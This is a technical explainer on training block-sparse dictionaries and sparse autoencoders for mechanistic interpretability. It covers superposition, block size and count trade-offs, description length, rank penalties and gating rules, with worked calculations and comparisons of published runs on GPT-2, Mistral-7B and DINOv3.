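# Training block-sparse dictionaries at scale: sizes, failures, costs and published runs

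## Flat and block-sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one to break each activation into a few parts that a person can interpret. In the ordinary design, each part is a single direction in the space of activations. A block-sparse dictionary instead uses groups of directions that switch on and off together, because some of what a network represents seems to vary along several dimensions at once. Both designs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Both descend from sparse dictionary learning, an older technique for writing a signal as a combination of a few entries from a large learned set, called the dictionary.

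### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activation. The model's architecture fixes the length of this list, d, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Mistral-7B. Vision models have a similar list for each patch of an image. Geometrically, an activation is a point in d-dimensional space.

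Reading the list one number at a time reveals little, because a single coordinate tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) adopts from Elhage et al. (2022). In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word being a weekday or a passage being in French. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are almost perpendicular, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction from the larger set.

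Feature directions that are not orthogonal interfere with each other. If two feature directions of unit length have an inner product of 0.05, a feature with strength 10 along one of them produces a false reading of 0.5 along the other. These errors stay small as long as only a few features are active on any one token. This sparsity also gives researchers a chance of recovering the features.

### The flat sparse autoencoder

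A flat sparse autoencoder (flat SAE) attempts that recovery. Its encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a learned matrix $E$, adds a learned offset $e$, and applies a simple function $\sigma$ that sets negative values to zero. The result is the code $a$, a list of m numbers, one for each "latent", and m is usually several times larger than d. The decoder holds one direction $u_j$ per latent and adds the directions up in proportion to the code:

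$$a = \sigma(Ex + e), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j u_j .$$

Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$. Reconstruction alone would be useless as a goal, since an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions can copy its input without separating one feature from another. The objective therefore also limits the code. In the version that Dalili and Mahdavi analyse, training minimises

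$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j} |a_j|$$

over a large sample of activations, with every $u_j$ held at unit length. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the $\ell_1$ penalty, charges for each unit of activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Unit length matters because training could otherwise shrink the code and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Another common design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code on each token, so the designer sets the number of active latents directly.

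An engineer runs the large model over a text corpus, collects the activations at one layer and trains the dictionary on them, without labels. Afterwards someone looks at the tokens on which a latent fires and tries to work out what they have in common. A dictionary is "flat" if its latents are not grouped, so each has one decoder direction and switches on or off by itself.

### Weekdays on a circle

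A single direction represents some features poorly. Dalili and Mahdavi, following earlier work by Engels and colleagues, describe language models' representations of weekdays and of months as circular. They also report that moving an activation around the circle in Mistral-7B changes the probabilities the model gives to day or month names, which suggests that the circle plays a part in the model's computation.

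If the seven days of the week sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero, a single direction records position along only one line. On the line through Monday, Tuesday and Sunday land at the same spot (0.62), so one latent cannot distinguish them. Two perpendicular axes would locate every day exactly, but they need four latents because the latents of an ordinary SAE take no negative values. The $\ell_1$ penalty also works against this arrangement. A point halfway between two axes needs 0.71 of each, for a total penalty of 1.41, whereas an extra latent pointing directly at it reconstructs it with a penalty of 1.

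Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general version for a feature that spreads evenly over a sphere in its own subspace. If the penalty is not too large, adding any direction that lies in the subspace but is not one of the basis directions lowers the average $\ell_1$ objective, even though the basis already spans the subspace. The proof assumes the best possible code for every input, and they do not claim that it carries over to TopK.

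TopK needs many directions to represent a multidimensional feature when too few latents can fire on it. Suppose the limit on active latents leaves only one for the weekday feature, and the reconstruction must come within a tenth of the radius of every point on the circle. Neighbouring directions can then be at most about 11.5 degrees apart, so covering the circle takes 32 of them. For a feature that spans r dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of directions grows at least in proportion to $(t/\varepsilon)^{r-1}$, where t is the radius and $\varepsilon$ the accepted error. If as many latents can fire on the feature as it has dimensions, a basis is enough.

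Either way, the likely outcome is feature splitting, where one feature is spread over many latents that each cover a slice of it. For example, seven latents, one per day, can describe the individual days of the week perfectly well, but nothing in the dictionary then records that the seven belong together or that Monday is next to Tuesday.

How much this matters is debatable. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* points out that a group of SAE features can jointly reveal a manifold (a smooth, usually curved shape) that no single feature covers. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun of Goodfire, also argues that flat SAEs fragment manifolds more than they lose them, and that reassembling the pieces takes a separate statistical analysis after training. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept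 Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an idealised flat decoder captures a manifold compactly. So a flat dictionary can represent the circle, and the case for blocks is that training should group the features, instead of a later analysis.

### The block-sparse model

Block-sparse dictionaries start from a different guess about how activations arise. An activation is a sum of contributions from s active blocks, and each contribution can be any point in that block's own subspace:

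$$x = \sum_{g \in A} D_g z_g + \varepsilon, \qquad |A| = s .$$

Here $D_g$ is a d × b matrix whose columns are the directions of block g, and the b numbers in $z_g$ give the contribution's position in the block's subspace. A is the set of active blocks, out of G total, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. On the word "Tuesday" in a legal contract, a weekday block would contribute the Tuesday point of its ring, and another block would contribute a point for legal language. Sparsity applies only to the choice of blocks, so the coordinates inside an active block vary freely and may be negative. With b = 1, the model is a flat dictionary, except that its coefficients may be negative.

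*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) derives this equation from a more general picture, in which each feature is a manifold and an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. To get blocks, it assumes that each manifold fits inside a linear subspace of b dimensions. b may have to be larger than the manifold's own dimension. A circle is one-dimensional but lies in a plane, so b must be at least 2, and a helix, also one-dimensional, needs b to be at least 3.

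They then work out the most probable code for a given x. Each block is active independently with probability $\pi$, and the coordinates of an active block fall uniformly inside a ball of volume V. For a fixed dictionary with orthonormal columns in each block, the most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big\|x - \sum_{g} D_g z_g\Big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\Big),$$

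where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The charge for switching a block on rises as blocks become rarer, and a block costs the same whether it uses one coordinate or all b. This is the contrast with the $\ell_1$ penalty, which bills every coordinate separately and so rewards extra directions. Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, and every practical design approximates it somehow.

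The model also requires the blocks to be nearly perpendicular. Let $\mu$ be the largest inner product between a unit vector in one block and a unit vector in another. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a classical guarantee that a greedy search finds the right blocks whenever $s < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, which allows up to ten active blocks for $\mu = 0.05$. The guarantee assumes a known dictionary and noiseless inputs, and it does not cover the learned encoders people train in practice, which have to pick the blocks in one pass.

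Researchers also disagree about where block sparsity applies. Fel and colleagues, who work on vision models, suspect it would be the wrong assumption if applied directly to language, much as single directions are wrong for manifolds. Dalili and Mahdavi, however, apply it to language models.

### Three families of dictionary

Subspace dictionaries implement the equation above almost directly. SASA, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi, multiplies the activation by an encoder matrix, splits the result into G blocks of b numbers and decodes only the s blocks with the largest Euclidean norm. A penalty on each block's combined encoder and decoder map lets the block use fewer than b dimensions when its feature needs fewer. Fel and colleagues propose three designs, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The "vanilla" version selects blocks by norm, as SASA does. The Grassmannian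 version requires the columns of each block to be orthonormal and reuses the decoder as the encoder, up to one learned scale factor. The Group Lasso version does not fix the number of active blocks. It reduces the norm of every block's code by a set amount and zeroes any code whose norm was below that amount.

Mixtures of local regions do not assume that an activation is a sum of features. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that divides the activation space into K regions. Region j has a centre $\mu_j$ and a matrix $W_j$ of R directions along which its members vary. Each member has the form $x = \mu_j + W_j z + \varepsilon$. Training uses gradient descent to find the centres, directions, noise and region weights that make the observed activations as likely as possible. For a new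 activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each region produced it, called the region's responsibility. The reconstruction is the average of the regions' reconstructions, weighted by responsibility. R corresponds to b, but each region also stores its centre and so uses R + 1 columns.

Fel and colleagues object that responsibilities sum to one and represent uncertainty about which single region applies, so they cannot represent two features being present together. For example, "Tuesday" in a contract has to fall in a region that covers the combination. But a region has a definite location, unlike a subspace through the origin, so it suits features whose activations cluster far from the origin.

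The remaining family makes each unit a small nonlinear autoencoder with a low-dimensional code. An example is SMixAE, from Francel's 2026 paper on unsupervised manifold discovery in language models. The position of the nonlinear step affects what a unit can represent. A nonlinear decoder can bend the code into a curved surface, so the unit follows a manifold without filling the flat subspace around it. A rectifier on the code, followed by a linear decoder, only confines the output to a cone inside a flat subspace, because the coordinates cannot go negative. Fel and colleagues criticise SMixAE's rectifier for this reason and propose a signed code instead.

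### Letters, and the trouble with k

Four letters describe the size of any of these dictionaries: d for the activation dimension, b for the directions per block, G for the number of blocks and s for the active blocks per token. The total number of decoder directions, G times b, is the number of columns. It is the fair measure of size beside a flat SAE, whose columns are simply its m latents. The published notation varies:

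| Quantity | Letter | Dalili and Mahdavi | Fel and colleagues | Shafran and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation dimension | d | d | d | d |
| Directions per block | b | r | b; k in an appendix | R |
| Number of blocks | G | K | G | K |
| Active blocks per token | s | s | k; ℓ in an appendix | none (one region per activation) |

Papers use the letter k for different quantities. Fel and colleagues use it for the number of active blocks in their main text and for the block dimension in the appendix that describes their training sweep. Dalili and Mahdavi use it as an index over blocks and also for the number of flat directions that may fire together, and Shafran and colleagues use it as an index over regions. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, uses k for a dimension when it treats an MFA region as a "k-dimensional affine subspace". In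 a TopK SAE, k counts single latents. So "k = 16" may mean sixteen active blocks in one paper and sixteen-dimensional blocks in another. Even when k counts blocks, the flat SAE with the same number of active coordinates has s times b active latents, not s.

### The decisions in order

Training a block-sparse dictionary requires first choosing b and G, which together fix the number of columns, and then the gate, the rule that determines which blocks are active on a given token. Rotating the basis inside a block, and the code with it, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the designer also has to decide whether to constrain the columns and how to read the coordinates. During training, some blocks may never fire, some may duplicate others, and some may use only one of their dimensions. The designer needs a way to detect and fix each of these failures. The budget has to cover both the dictionary's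 own computation and the runs of the large model that supply the activations. The designer also needs a fair test against a flat SAE and a sense of how far the planned run would go beyond published ones.

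## Choosing the block size and the number of blocks

If we choose b and G by training several dictionaries and keeping the one with the lowest reconstruction error, we will pick the largest dictionary. Fel and colleagues trained their three featurizers on patch activations from the final layer of DINOv3, an image model with d = 768, and measured how much of the variance of unseen activations each one reconstructed. The reconstructed variance rose with G, s and b in all three designs. This is expected because a dictionary with an extra block, an extra active block or an extra column in each block can match the smaller dictionary by leaving the addition at zero.

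The trend with b also depends on what is held fixed. In the DINOv3 runs, G and s are fixed as b grows, so a dictionary with b = 6 has six times as many columns and active numbers as one with b = 1. Dalili and Mahdavi instead fixed both totals on GPT-2 Small, at 12,288 columns and 120 active numbers, and found the opposite trend. They scored each dictionary by how well GPT-2 still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation, with 100% for the original activation and 0% for an activation set to zero. The score fell from 99.0% with blocks of two to 98.4% with blocks of eight. Columns in the same block are selected together, so smaller blocks allow more combinations of 120 active columns.

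Better reconstruction can also come with worse features. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built synthetic activations from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, with four features present in each sample. They then trained block dictionaries with four, six and eight active blocks. Recovery of the known features got worse with each increase because the spare blocks let the dictionary split features, and with eight active blocks no feature was still contained in a single block.

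### Description length

Fel and colleagues compare dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. A larger dictionary leaves less error to correct, but its codes take more bits, so increasing its size doesn't always reduce the total.

They first settled how much error is tolerable. They degraded DINOv3 activations by coarser and coarser rounding and gave the results to frozen linear classifiers. Classification and segmentation barely suffered until the rounded activations kept only about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% to retain 95% of its accuracy. The headline comparison uses the looser floor, an error of 20% of the variance. With $\delta$ for the tolerated error, the cost in bits per activation is

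$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{s} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + L_{\text{dictionary}} .$$

The first term is the cost of naming which s of the G blocks are active. The other three are

$$L_{\text{code}} = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tfrac12 \log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{residual}} = \sum_{a=1}^{d} \tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\nu_a}{\delta}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{dictionary}} = \frac{G\,b\,(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N .$$

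Here $p_g$ is the share of tokens on which block g fires, $\sigma_{gj}^2$ is the variance of its code along the j-th principal direction when it fires, $\nu_a$ is the variance of the reconstruction error along its a-th principal direction, and N is the number of tokens encoded with the dictionary. A coordinate takes two bits if its variance is fifteen times the tolerated error, and less than half a bit if its variance is below the tolerated error. The last term spreads the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which has $b(d-b)$ free parameters per subspace, over all N tokens.

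The sweep crossed nine block sizes from 1 to 32 with four values of G (4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768) and four values of s (8, 16, 32 and 64). Fel and colleagues dropped any combination with more than 160,000 columns or more than 400 active numbers, which left 96 configurations for each featurizer. The second limit is needed because s × b has to stay well below d. A dictionary that can use 768 independent numbers to describe a 768-dimensional activation can copy it exactly.

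For the Grassmannian featurizer, whose blocks have orthonormal columns, the description was shortest with b between 2 and 4, and the best value tended to fall as G grew. The vanilla featurizer did best with b between 1 and 3, so in some settings its best block was a single direction. The Group Lasso featurizer could use the largest blocks and saved the most bits on identifying them, but it left a larger residual to encode. Fel and colleagues warn that these minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, and that only the direction of the effect is reliable.

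The column limit also excluded every block size above four from the widest dictionaries, so an optimum of six or eight could not have appeared there. Each comparison holds G and s fixed, which gives the b = 1 baseline fewer columns and fewer active numbers than the block dictionaries. The dictionary term hardly corrects for this. With 8,192 blocks of three, spread over a hypothetical 100 million tokens, it adds about 2.5 bits per token, while naming 32 active blocks takes about 300. Description length is therefore a reasonable guide to b when the number of columns is not tightly limited, but choosing b under a fixed column budget requires a different comparison.

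### The cost of naming the active units

Suppose the budget is 24,576 columns with 120 active numbers per token, which is the setting of SASA's main GPT-2 runs. A flat SAE has to name 120 latents out of 24,576. Naming one takes $\log_2 24{,}576 \approx 14.6$ bits, so 120 of them in order take about 1,750. The order does not matter, which saves $\log_2(120!) \approx 660$ bits:

$$\log_2\binom{24{,}576}{120} \approx 1{,}750 - 660 = 1{,}090 .$$

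If the same columns form 4,096 blocks of six, 120 active numbers means 20 active blocks. Naming one block takes exactly 12 bits, and

$$\log_2\binom{4{,}096}{20} \approx 240 - 61 \approx 180 .$$

The difference of about 910 bits is 7.6 bits for every active number. A flat SAE that could spend only 180 bits on names would have to manage with 15 active latents. The same sum for other block sizes, at the same two totals, gives:

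| Directions per block (b) | Blocks (G) | Active blocks (s) | Bits to name them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24,576 | 120 | 1,090 |
| 2 | 12,288 | 60 | 540 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 30 | 270 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 20 | 180 |
| 8 | 3,072 | 15 | 130 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 10 | 90 |

In the table, the number of bits needed to name the active blocks falls as blocks get larger, so choosing by this number alone would favor the largest possible blocks. But the count leaves out the residual. A dictionary whose columns were grouped into sixes at random would also need exactly 180 bits, but it would have a larger residual. Learned block dictionaries also lose some accuracy, since SASA reconstructs GPT-2 activations slightly less well than flat SAEs of the same size.

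The sum also omits the 120 values. Both dictionaries use the same number of values, but a block's coordinates can be negative, which adds as many as 120 sign bits. The formula treats every combination of latents as equally likely. Real latents fire at very different rates, and some tend to fire together, so a better code would shorten both lists. It would probably help the flat SAE more, because the latents that share one split feature have a pattern the code could use. So the true saving is likely to be smaller than 910 bits, but description length still favours some grouping.

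### How many dimensions a block uses

A block of six columns can hold a feature with fewer than six dimensions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) states that the block's decoder matrix can have any rank up to the block size b, so b is only an upper bound on the feature's dimension. One can measure how much of a block is in use by collecting its code on all the tokens where it fires and computing the variances $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_b$ along the code's principal directions. Three common summaries of these variances all equal 1 when the block uses a single direction and b when it uses all its directions equally.

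- The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest, $\sum_j v_j / v_1$. (Fel and colleagues write it as a ratio of squared matrix norms. Taken on the covariance matrix instead of the codes, that ratio squares each variance and comes out lower.)
- The participation ratio is $(\sum_j v_j)^2 / \sum_j v_j^2$.
- The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, $\exp(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j)$ with $q_j = v_j/\sum_i v_i$.

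Utilization is the effective rank divided by b. A block of six with variances 5, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 has a stable rank of 2.0, a participation ratio of 2.4 and an effective rank of 2.6, so its utilization is 0.43. Dalili and Mahdavi define "effective rank" differently, as the smallest number of singular values of the block's combined encoder and decoder map whose squares make up at least 90% of the total. If those squares were 5, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the effective rank by this definition would be 2.

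In the DINOv3 sweep, the mean stable rank levelled off between two and four, near three, even when blocks had sixteen columns. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's features are on average roughly three-dimensional. Utilization at b = 16 fits that conclusion less neatly. It was about 0.6 to 0.66 for the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers, which is an effective rank of about ten. For the Group Lasso featurizer, whose shrinkage concentrates each block on a few directions, it was about 0.17, an effective rank below three.

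So the same blocks look three-dimensional by one measure and ten-dimensional by another. Both can be right. If one direction of a sixteen-column block holds a third of the variance and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. The stable rank is sensitive to the strongest direction, while the effective rank, which is based on entropy, is sensitive to the long tail of weaker ones. Neither measure can show whether that tail belongs to the feature or consists of noise and leakage from other features. The evidence for sixteen-column blocks is also limited, because the limits on columns and active numbers left only four such configurations per featurizer.

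In one case, the low-variance dimensions of a block held real structure. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with b = 16 on InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. One block responded to curves at every orientation. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output circled once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. To check that the extra loops were not an artefact, Fel and colleagues fed the same block a pure circle plus noise, and each higher loop then held only 0.04%. A block with b = 2, which is enough to represent orientation as a simple circle, would have lost about 40% of the variance that this block captured.

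### Blocks that are too small

Dalili and Mahdavi give the clearest theoretical argument against small units. Take a feature that spans r dimensions, look at its points at distance t from the origin, and ask how many unit directions a dictionary needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of every such point if at most q directions may be active on the feature at once. For q smaller than r, the number N satisfies

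$$N \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{(r-q)/q} .$$

The exponent is (r − q)/q, where r is the feature's dimension and q is the number of directions that may fire. When q = 1, this is r − 1, as in the weekday example. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the accepted error multiplies the bound by 32 if one direction may fire, by 4 if two may, and by 2 if three may. Once six may fire, a basis of six directions reconstructs every point exactly, so the bound stops growing as the accepted error shrinks.

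The proof is a counting argument. Any q directions span a subspace of at most q dimensions. The points of the feature's sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that subspace form a thin band, whose area shrinks in proportion to $(\varepsilon/t)^{r-q}$. N directions give at most $qN^q$ such subspaces. Their bands must together cover the feature, so $N^q$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{r-q}$, and taking the q-th root gives the bound.

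The theorem's counting argument for single directions also works for blocks. If only one block of size b may fire on a feature of dimension r > b, there are only G subspaces to choose from, so G must grow at least in proportion to $(t/\varepsilon)^{r-b}$. For example, covering a six-dimensional feature with one active block of size two takes sixteen times as many blocks each time the error is halved. If three such blocks may fire together, three are enough to represent the feature with zero error. Small blocks therefore cause unbounded splitting only when the gate allows too few active blocks for the feature. Otherwise, they split it into a small, fixed number of pieces, a milder problem that a later analysis might repair.

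Dalili and Mahdavi's bound is also limited by the assumption that the feature's points fill a whole patch of the sphere in its subspace. The seven weekdays do not, and seven directions cover them perfectly however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. A helix does not either, because it has only isolated points at any one distance from the origin. The constant C depends on r, q and the size of the patch and has no stated value, so the bound gives the rate at which the number of directions grows but not the number needed. It also measures the worst-case error over all points, while training minimises an average.

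Other active features weaken the bound further. With s active features whose subspaces overlap by up to $\mu$, and noise of size up to $\eta$, the bound holds with $\varepsilon$ replaced by $\varepsilon + \eta + \mu s t$. At $\mu = 0.05$ and s = 10, the last term alone is half the feature's radius, so the bound stops growing long before the error becomes small. The bound also describes only what a dictionary can represent and doesn't predict what training will find.

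Dalili and Mahdavi fill some of this gap with experiments on synthetic activations, each a sum of four out of 256 known features with dimensions from 1 to 16. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 columns. With 64 active latents, a sixteen-dimensional feature occupied about 32 latents, or two per dimension, as expected when latents cannot be negative. With 32 active latents, the same kind of feature spread over 647, and the dictionary explained only 47% of the variance in the feature's subspace, down from 93%. Four-dimensional features stayed at about eight latents in both runs. The number of latents per feature jumped when the budget became tight, starting with the widest features, as the bound suggests.

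Block dictionaries on the same data show the effect of making blocks too small. With four active blocks of size sixteen, a sixteen-dimensional feature took 1.2 blocks on average, and the dictionary explained 96% of its variance. With four active blocks of size eight, it took 2.1 blocks, close to the minimum of two, but the explained variance dropped to 83%. Each feature used about two of the four active blocks, leaving too few for the other features present, rather than shattering across many blocks.

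On GPT-2 the effect shows up as absorption, where a unit for a general feature stays inactive on inputs where other units carry the information. Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption for the first letters of words and for ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours. With 24,576 columns and 120 active numbers, absorption for the concept families averaged 23.9% with blocks of six and 43.4% with blocks of two. For first letters it was 11.3% and 13.9%. The smaller blocks increased absorption much more for the concept families, where one would expect several dimensions to matter, than for first letters.

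A finer comparison at 12,288 columns, again with 120 active numbers, is less clean:

| Directions per block | Active blocks | Next-token score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Accuracy in naming the family member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

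For the last column of the table, a classifier had to identify, for example, which weekday a token names, using at most 24 columns of the code. As block size grows, family absorption improves steadily, the next-token score gets slightly worse, and the other two columns show no clear trend. The ranking of block sizes also depends on the sparsity. With 240 active numbers, blocks of eight had a family absorption of 50.5%, worse than the 36.6% of blocks of six. With only 30, blocks of two had about half the first-letter absorption of blocks of six (7.7% against 14.9%). Part of the trend in family absorption may come from the scoring, which counts a whole block as one unit and so gives a block with more columns more room to account for a family by itself.

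### Oversized blocks with a rank penalty

If small blocks split features and the right size is unknown, one option is to make every block larger than necessary and add a penalty that discourages it from using unneeded dimensions. SASA penalizes the nuclear norm of each block's combined map $D_gE_g$, the product of its decoder and encoder. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so every dimension the block passes through adds to the penalty, and dimensions passed through more strongly add more.

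The penalty removes weak directions and slightly shrinks strong ones. Let v be the variance of the feature along some direction, averaged over all tokens, including those where the block is off. If no other block covers that direction and the block reproduces it at scale w, the objective contains $v(1-w)^2 + \lambda w$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best scale is $w = 1 - \lambda/(2v)$, or zero when v is below $\lambda/2$.

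In theory, this makes oversized blocks safe. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in r dimensions, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any block size of at least r works. If only one block may be active and $\lambda$ is below $t^2/r$, every optimal solution sends practically all of the feature's points to one block, and that block's map spans exactly the feature's subspace. Like the covering bound, this result applies only to a feature in isolation.

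The test of the penalty used synthetic activations that combined eight of 128 features, each with one to eight dimensions. The dictionary had 128 blocks of ten columns, with eight blocks active. The penalty lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, by the 90% count described earlier. For blocks matched to eight-dimensional features, the rank fell only from 8.1 to 7.9. The penalty also lowered explained variance from 98.3% to 97.2%.

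The penalty moves block dimensions in the right direction and spares the wide features. But a block that needs one dimension still uses four, so reading feature dimensions off these blocks would overestimate the simplest ones by a factor of four. A heavier penalty would remove more of the extra dimensions but also shrink the real directions. Because the objective averages over tokens, a block that fires on one token in a thousand has only a thousandth of its variance to offset the penalty, which stays the same size. With the objective as Dalili and Mahdavi print it, the penalty should therefore thin out the blocks of rare features before those of common ones.

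Oversized blocks also waste columns. The penalty can reduce a block of six to one useful dimension, but the other five columns stay in the block, where no other feature can use them.

### Mixed sizes

Only a dictionary with blocks of several sizes would use the saved columns. In theory, the case for one is strong. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that when all blocks had three columns, a single block sometimes represented up to three unrelated linear features, which is the opposite error from splitting. They replaced their 256 blocks of three with 128 single directions, 38 blocks of two and 90 blocks of three, which reduced the number of columns from 768 to 474.

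All four selection rules tried with the mixed dictionary failed. Choosing blocks by norm favoured the blocks of three, and the corrections did no better. One correction subtracted from each block's score an amount proportional to the block's size. This has some theoretical support, since the penalty for activating a block in the derivation by Fel and colleagues includes the volume of the ball its code lies in, which usually grows with b.

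The failure seems to come more from training than from the model. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the mixed dictionary would reach a lower loss than the uniform one with the best assignment of features to blocks, but gradient descent never found that assignment. A feature settles in some block during the first few passes over the data, and moving it to a better-fitting block would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it. MOLT, a related design that uses a sparse mixture of low-rank linear maps, does have several ranks, but the designer fixes them and the task is different. The block dictionaries that people have trained successfully on activations use a uniform block size.

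### What a fixed column budget costs

If the total number of columns is fixed, increasing the block size b reduces the number of blocks G. For example, 24,576 columns can form 12,288 blocks of two or 4,096 blocks of six. If the number of active coefficients per token is also fixed, larger blocks mean that fewer blocks are active on each token. With 120 active coefficients, 20 blocks of six are active instead of 60 blocks of two.

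The effect of block size depends on the dimensions of the features, which nobody knows beforehand. If most features are single directions, blocks of six either leave five columns unused or combine several unrelated features, and a label for such a block has to cover all of them. If many are three-dimensional, blocks of six leave half the columns unused, while blocks of two need two blocks for each feature and a large enough limit on active blocks to use both. Fel and colleagues found that the advantage of larger blocks shrank as G grew, because a wide dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks. With more columns, a small b harms reconstruction less, but a feature may still be split across several blocks.

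Adding blocks does not eliminate splitting either. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained dictionaries with 128, 256 and 512 blocks on their 128 synthetic features, and some features split across blocks in every case. This happened even with exactly one block per feature and b equal to the largest dimension any feature needed.

In practice, people have chosen modest block sizes. After sweeping many configurations on the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram chose blocks of three, which agrees with the description-length result. Dalili and Mahdavi used blocks of six for GPT-2 and eight for Mistral-7B, with a rank penalty and 4,096 blocks in both cases. The larger blocks for language may reflect a real difference between the models, or only the different measures used to choose the sizes. A direct check is to train small dictionaries at two or three block sizes, with the same total number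 of columns and the same number of active coefficients, and compare the spread of effective ranks across blocks. This takes much less compute than a full run. If many blocks use all their dimensions, b is probably too small. If most blocks have an effective rank near one, the columns would be more useful as additional blocks.

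## The rule that decides which blocks are active

For each token, a gate sets most of the G blocks to zero. Let $p_g$ be the b numbers that the encoder produces for block g, and $z_g$ their values after the gate. Gates for subspace dictionaries rank or threshold blocks by the Euclidean norm $\|p_g\|$. The norm is the natural score because rotating the basis inside a block changes the individual coordinates but not the norm.

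### Why nobody computes the exact answer

The Bayesian derivation of block sparsity led to an objective that adds the squared error to a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active block. If we know which blocks are active, ordinary least squares gives the best code. Finding the active blocks is hard because there are about $2^{180}$ ways to choose 20 blocks out of 4,096, and how much a block helps depends on which others are active. Fel and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Eldar and Bölcskei that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

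The problem is easy to solve exactly when all the blocks are perpendicular to each other and have orthonormal columns, because the objective then separates into one small problem per block. Keeping block $g$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective, and dropping it adds $\tfrac12\|p_g\|^2$ in extra error, where $p_g = D_g^\top x$. The exact solution therefore keeps the blocks with $\|p_g\| > \sqrt{2\lambda}$ and leaves their codes unchanged. Most practical gates apply some version of this rule to dictionaries where it is not exact, because 24,576 columns cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions.

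Block orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy search that handles overlap between blocks better than a one-pass encoder, which computes every block's response once and chooses all s blocks from those responses. The search first picks the block whose response to the activation has the largest norm. It then refits the codes of all the blocks picked so far by least squares, subtracts the reconstruction from the activation, and repeats on what is left until it has s blocks.

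A short calculation shows what the single pass gives up. Suppose the columns in each block are orthonormal and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, as in the Grassmannian featurizer up to a scale factor. On a noiseless input whose true active set is A, the response of block g is

$$p_g = z^*_g + \sum_{h \in A,\, h \neq g} D_g^\top D_h z^*_h ,$$

where $z^*$ is the true code. Each term in the sum has norm at most $\mu\|z^*_h\|$, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two blocks. If the active blocks have norms between $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$, an active block responds with at least $t_{\min} - (s-1)\mu\, t_{\max}$ and an inactive one with at most $s\mu\, t_{\max}$. The one-pass ranking is therefore certain to be right if

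$$(2s-1)\,\mu < \frac{t_{\min}}{t_{\max}} .$$

The greedy search has the same guarantee with 1 on the right-hand side, so it works for any mixture of strong and weak features. The single pass needs the active features to have similar strengths. With $\mu = 0.05$, the weakest must be at least 35% as strong as the strongest when four blocks are active, and at least 95% as strong when ten are. Otherwise, leakage from a strong feature can outrank a weak active one. For instance, a feature of strength 10 can produce a false reading of 0.5, which outranks a real feature of strength 0.4. The greedy search avoids this by subtracting the strong feature first.

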